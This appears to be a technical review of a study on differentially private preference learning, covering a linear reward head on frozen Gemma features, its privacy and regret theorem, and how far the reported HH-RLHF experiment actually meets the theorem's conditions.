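Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised training procedure can depend on any one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

P(output from D is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in E) + δ.

Smaller values mean stronger protection. Suppose an attacker knows every record but one and considers two versions of that record equally likely. If δ is negligible, seeing the trained model can make the attacker at most 62% sure of the right version at ε = 0.5, 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2.

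Cho and Sun define a record as a whole comparison, including the prompt and both responses. The guarantee applies to each record, so the effective ε for someone who contributed ten comparisons is ten times as large. Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024) protect only the label when they estimate rewards, and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) extends the theory of label privacy to policies with a KL penalty. Protecting labels is enough for annotators who judge public texts, but not for users whose own prompts are in the data.

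### Why a linear head suits noisy training

The standard private training method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each comparison in a batch. It clips any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C. The method needs a limit because the noise has to hide the largest contribution any comparison could make. But clipping many gradients distorts the average.

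For a linear head, the gradient of one comparison is −(1 − p)z. If ‖φ‖ ≤ L, the gradient's norm is at most 2L, so clipping at C = 2L leaves it unchanged and privacy adds only zero-mean noise. Cho and Sun argue that training a policy directly gives no such bound, because the gradients contain ∇log π(y | x) = ∇π/π and π can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The advantage comes from using a linear model on fixed features, whether one learns a reward or a policy. Suppose the policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(w·φ), with φ fixed. Then ∇log π is φ(x, y) minus the policy's average φ, so its norm is at most 2L, however unlikely the response is. For such a policy, direct preference optimisation (DPO) becomes the same logistic regression with θ = w/η. A reward model with a trainable backbone does not have this 2L bound.

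Training few parameters also helps, because DP-SGD adds noise to each one, and the length of the noise vector grows like the square root of their number. For the same C, the noise vector is about 7 times longer for the 102,400 LoRA parameters of Cho and Sun's baselines than for the 2,049 parameters of their head. But parameter count is not the whole explanation. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) found that models on hand-designed image features beat deep networks trained end to end at moderate privacy levels, despite having more trainable parameters. Fixed features also made training converge faster.

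A separate gradient for each comparison is easy to store for a head, but for a model with over 30 billion parameters a single one takes more than 100 gigabytes, according to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Jiang and colleagues avoid computing these separate gradients by protecting only the label. Swapping the label changes the gradient along one direction, which the texts determine. For a linear head that direction is z, since the gradient is −(1 − p)z with one label and pz with the other. They randomly rescale the loss, which adds noise along that direction only, and have trained policies with up to 32 billion parameters this way. Private policy training is therefore practical at that scale when the prompts and responses are public.

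### Why the policy costs no further privacy

Anything computed from a private output without using the data again is equally private, a property called post-processing. Developers can therefore use a private θ for best-of-N or reinforcement learning without increasing ε. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same property but also makes the policy training private, because that stage uses another dataset of prompts. If the prompts are public, only the reward model needs privacy protection.

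Quick refitting is one of the main attractions of a frozen backbone, but the privacy budget limits how often a head can be refitted to the same private data. By the basic composition rule, ten heads fitted to the same comparisons at ε = 1 each use up ε = 10 in total. Choosing a layer or a penalty by comparing fits on private data therefore uses some of the budget, even if it takes only seconds of computation.

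### The theorem

Cho and Sun make four assumptions:

1. The comparisons are independent, both responses come from the reference policy, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
2. The true reward is linear in φ, with bounded features and weights.
3. The smallest eigenvalue of the difference covariance Σ, here λ_min, is above zero, so the comparisons cover every direction.
4. No candidate policy makes any response more than a fixed factor likelier than the reference policy does.

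If n ≥ (32L²/λ_min) log(d/ρ), then with probability at least 1 − ρ the policy's loss on the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the fast non-private rate described earlier, and the other is the cost of privacy. The condition on n ensures that the training loss curves upwards in every direction, which keeps the noisy fit close to the fit without noise. That part of the proof doesn't use linear realisability, so the private head stays close to the non-private one even when the true reward is not linear.

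They also prove that in two of the three regimes, when ε ≤ 1, every private method does at least this badly on some problem, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The table treats η as fixed.

| Number of comparisons | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| n above 1/ε² | d/n | d/n |
| n between d/ε and 1/ε² | d/(n²ε²) | d/(n²ε²) |
| n below both | d/(n²ε²) | smaller, so the bounds may not match |

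The middle regime exists only if ε is below 1/d, which is about 0.0005 for d = 2,048. At the privacy levels people use, the top row applies, and privacy seems to make almost no difference. With 32,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5, the privacy term is 1/8,000 of the other term.

That is too optimistic, because the formula treats λ_min as a constant. In the proof, the privacy term contains 1/λ_min² and the statistical term contains 1/λ_min. Under the sampling assumption, λ_min is at most 2L²/d, so the ratio of the privacy term to the statistical term is at least of order d/(nε²), or about 0.26 in the same example. The omitted logarithms multiply the privacy term by another factor of about 5,500.

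Cho and Sun's simulations also suggest that privacy increases the loss more than the simple formula implies. With seven features, 1,000 comparisons and η = 1, doubling ε from 1 to 2 more than halved the loss, from about 0.043 to 0.020. The formula without its constants predicts a reduction of less than 0.1%. The simulations confirm that the loss falls as n and ε increase, but not that privacy noise is negligible above 1/ε² comparisons.

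The lower bound has a related gap. Only one of the d prompts in its hard example has features that vary, so λ_min is zero and the third assumption fails. Giving each of the other prompts its own feature with zero weight would probably repair the proof, but λ_min would then be 1/(2d), and the upper bound's hidden factors would grow with d.

### When the private policy is worse than no training

In the same simulations, Cho and Sun counted how often each private method produced a policy scoring below the reference policy. The two baselines were private DPO and a method that fit a private reward model on half the data and trained a private policy on the other half. The table shows results for ε = 1.

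| η | Comparisons | Private head | Private DPO | Private reward and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 2 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The private head has a large advantage when η is small and comparisons are plentiful. With 100 comparisons, it usually made the policy worse, and at η = 2 this happened far more often than with private DPO. Confining the noise to the reward model does not protect the policy from a bad reward model. The 100-comparison runs have about 14 comparisons per weight, close to the 16 in the language-model experiment, so they may be the better guide to that experiment.

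### The language-model experiment

Cho and Sun froze gemma-2b-it, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, and used DP-SGD to fit the head to 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They tested it on 8,000 more. For the baselines, they trained LoRA corrections to the last layer's attention matrices. The table gives averages over three runs, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Measure | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
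| Private linear head | reward accuracy | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | likelihood ranking | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward and policy | likelihood ranking | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The head is scored as right if it gives the preferred response a higher reward, while a policy is scored as right if it gives that response a higher total probability. Total probability tends to favour short responses, and DPO instead trains the probability relative to the reference policy. Cho and Sun also don't report how gemma-2b-it scores before private training, so one can't tell whether the training improved it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that even without privacy, most preference-tuned models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly by likelihood.

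Private policy training looks much better when judged by the responses it produces. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, had GPT-4o compare a 2.8-billion-parameter model's Reddit summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. The untrained model won 11.6% of the time. After private supervised fine-tuning and DPO at ε = 2, it won 62.0% of the time, compared with 64.5% without privacy. Privacy reduced the win rate more for Llama 3 8B on chatbot questions, from 59.1% to 45.8% at ε = 4. These runs also protected whole records, so scores of 52–53% probably reflect Cho and Sun's measure and baselines more than private policy training in general.

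Cho and Sun did not compare the quality of the responses the methods produce. They give one example of best-of-N with their head, in which the prompt asks for a company executive's phone number. The highest-scoring response gave an invented number when N was 2 or 4, and was a refusal when N was 8, 16 or 32.

### Is there a ceiling?

The head's accuracy rose by only 0.8 points when ε quadrupled. Cho and Sun take this as a sign that the frozen features limit accuracy, since less noise cannot make a linear head more expressive. Fitting the same head to the same data without noise would test this directly, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports that result.

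Results from other work are only rough substitutes. Kirin's non-private linear head reached 61.5% on HH-RLHF with a different backbone. Gao and Yang report 66% on the same dataset for a linear reward on frozen text embeddings, against 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, but they do not state the linear model's privacy level. GPT-2 is too old and weak to show what fine-tuning can achieve. Still, the 66% result makes it unlikely that linear heads on frozen features are limited to 60% in general.

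The limit could come from Gemma's last-layer features, as Cho and Sun suggest, or from something else common to all their runs. Each run made only two passes over the data, had few comparisons per weight, and cut every text at 256 tokens, which may have removed parts of some responses. If the limit does come from the features, the theorem's second assumption fails.

### Whether the theorem covers the experiment

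The theorem requires n ≥ (32L²/λ_min) log(d/ρ). No feature difference is longer than 2L, so the eigenvalues of Σ sum to at most 4L² and the smallest is at most 4L²/d. The condition therefore implies

n ≥ 8d log(d/ρ).

For d = 2,048 and ρ = 0.05, the minimum is about 174,000 comparisons, more than five times the 32,000 in the experiment. Under Cho and Sun's own sampling assumption, the tighter limit of 2L²/d doubles the minimum to about 348,000. HH-RLHF has only about 161,000 training comparisons in total, fewer than either minimum.

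These are best cases, which assume that the data cover every direction equally. If the eigenvalues fall like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, as in the earlier example, the condition requires over a billion comparisons.

The conclusion may still hold even though the condition fails. For Gaussian features with equal variance in every direction, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance from 32,000 comparisons would be about 56% of its true value, and the proof requires only 50%. But real representations are far from this ideal, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this head.

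The experiment departs from the theorem in other ways. Cho and Sun clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1.0 and report no rescaling of the features. After root-mean-square normalisation, but before the learned factors are applied, a vector of 2,048 numbers has a length of about 45. Clipping therefore probably shortened many gradients, and the design was meant to avoid such shortening. The theorem also concerns the exact KL-regularised policy, whereas best-of-N does not use η. Sampling among the N responses in proportion to exp(η r), as Q-Probe does, would be closer to the theorem.

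None of this affects the privacy guarantee or the measured accuracies. The guarantee depends only on the clipping, the noise and the accounting, and holds for any n and any true reward. But the experiment does not test the theorem, which also cannot explain why the head reached 59%.

Reducing the number of features could bring the two closer together. Gao and Yang use an eighth of their privacy budget to find the 20 directions along which the feature differences vary most, and fit their linear rewards only in those directions. With d = 20, the best-case minimum falls from 348,000 comparisons to about 1,900. This would require a stronger form of linear realisability, since people's reward would have to be linear in 20 numbers instead of 2,048.
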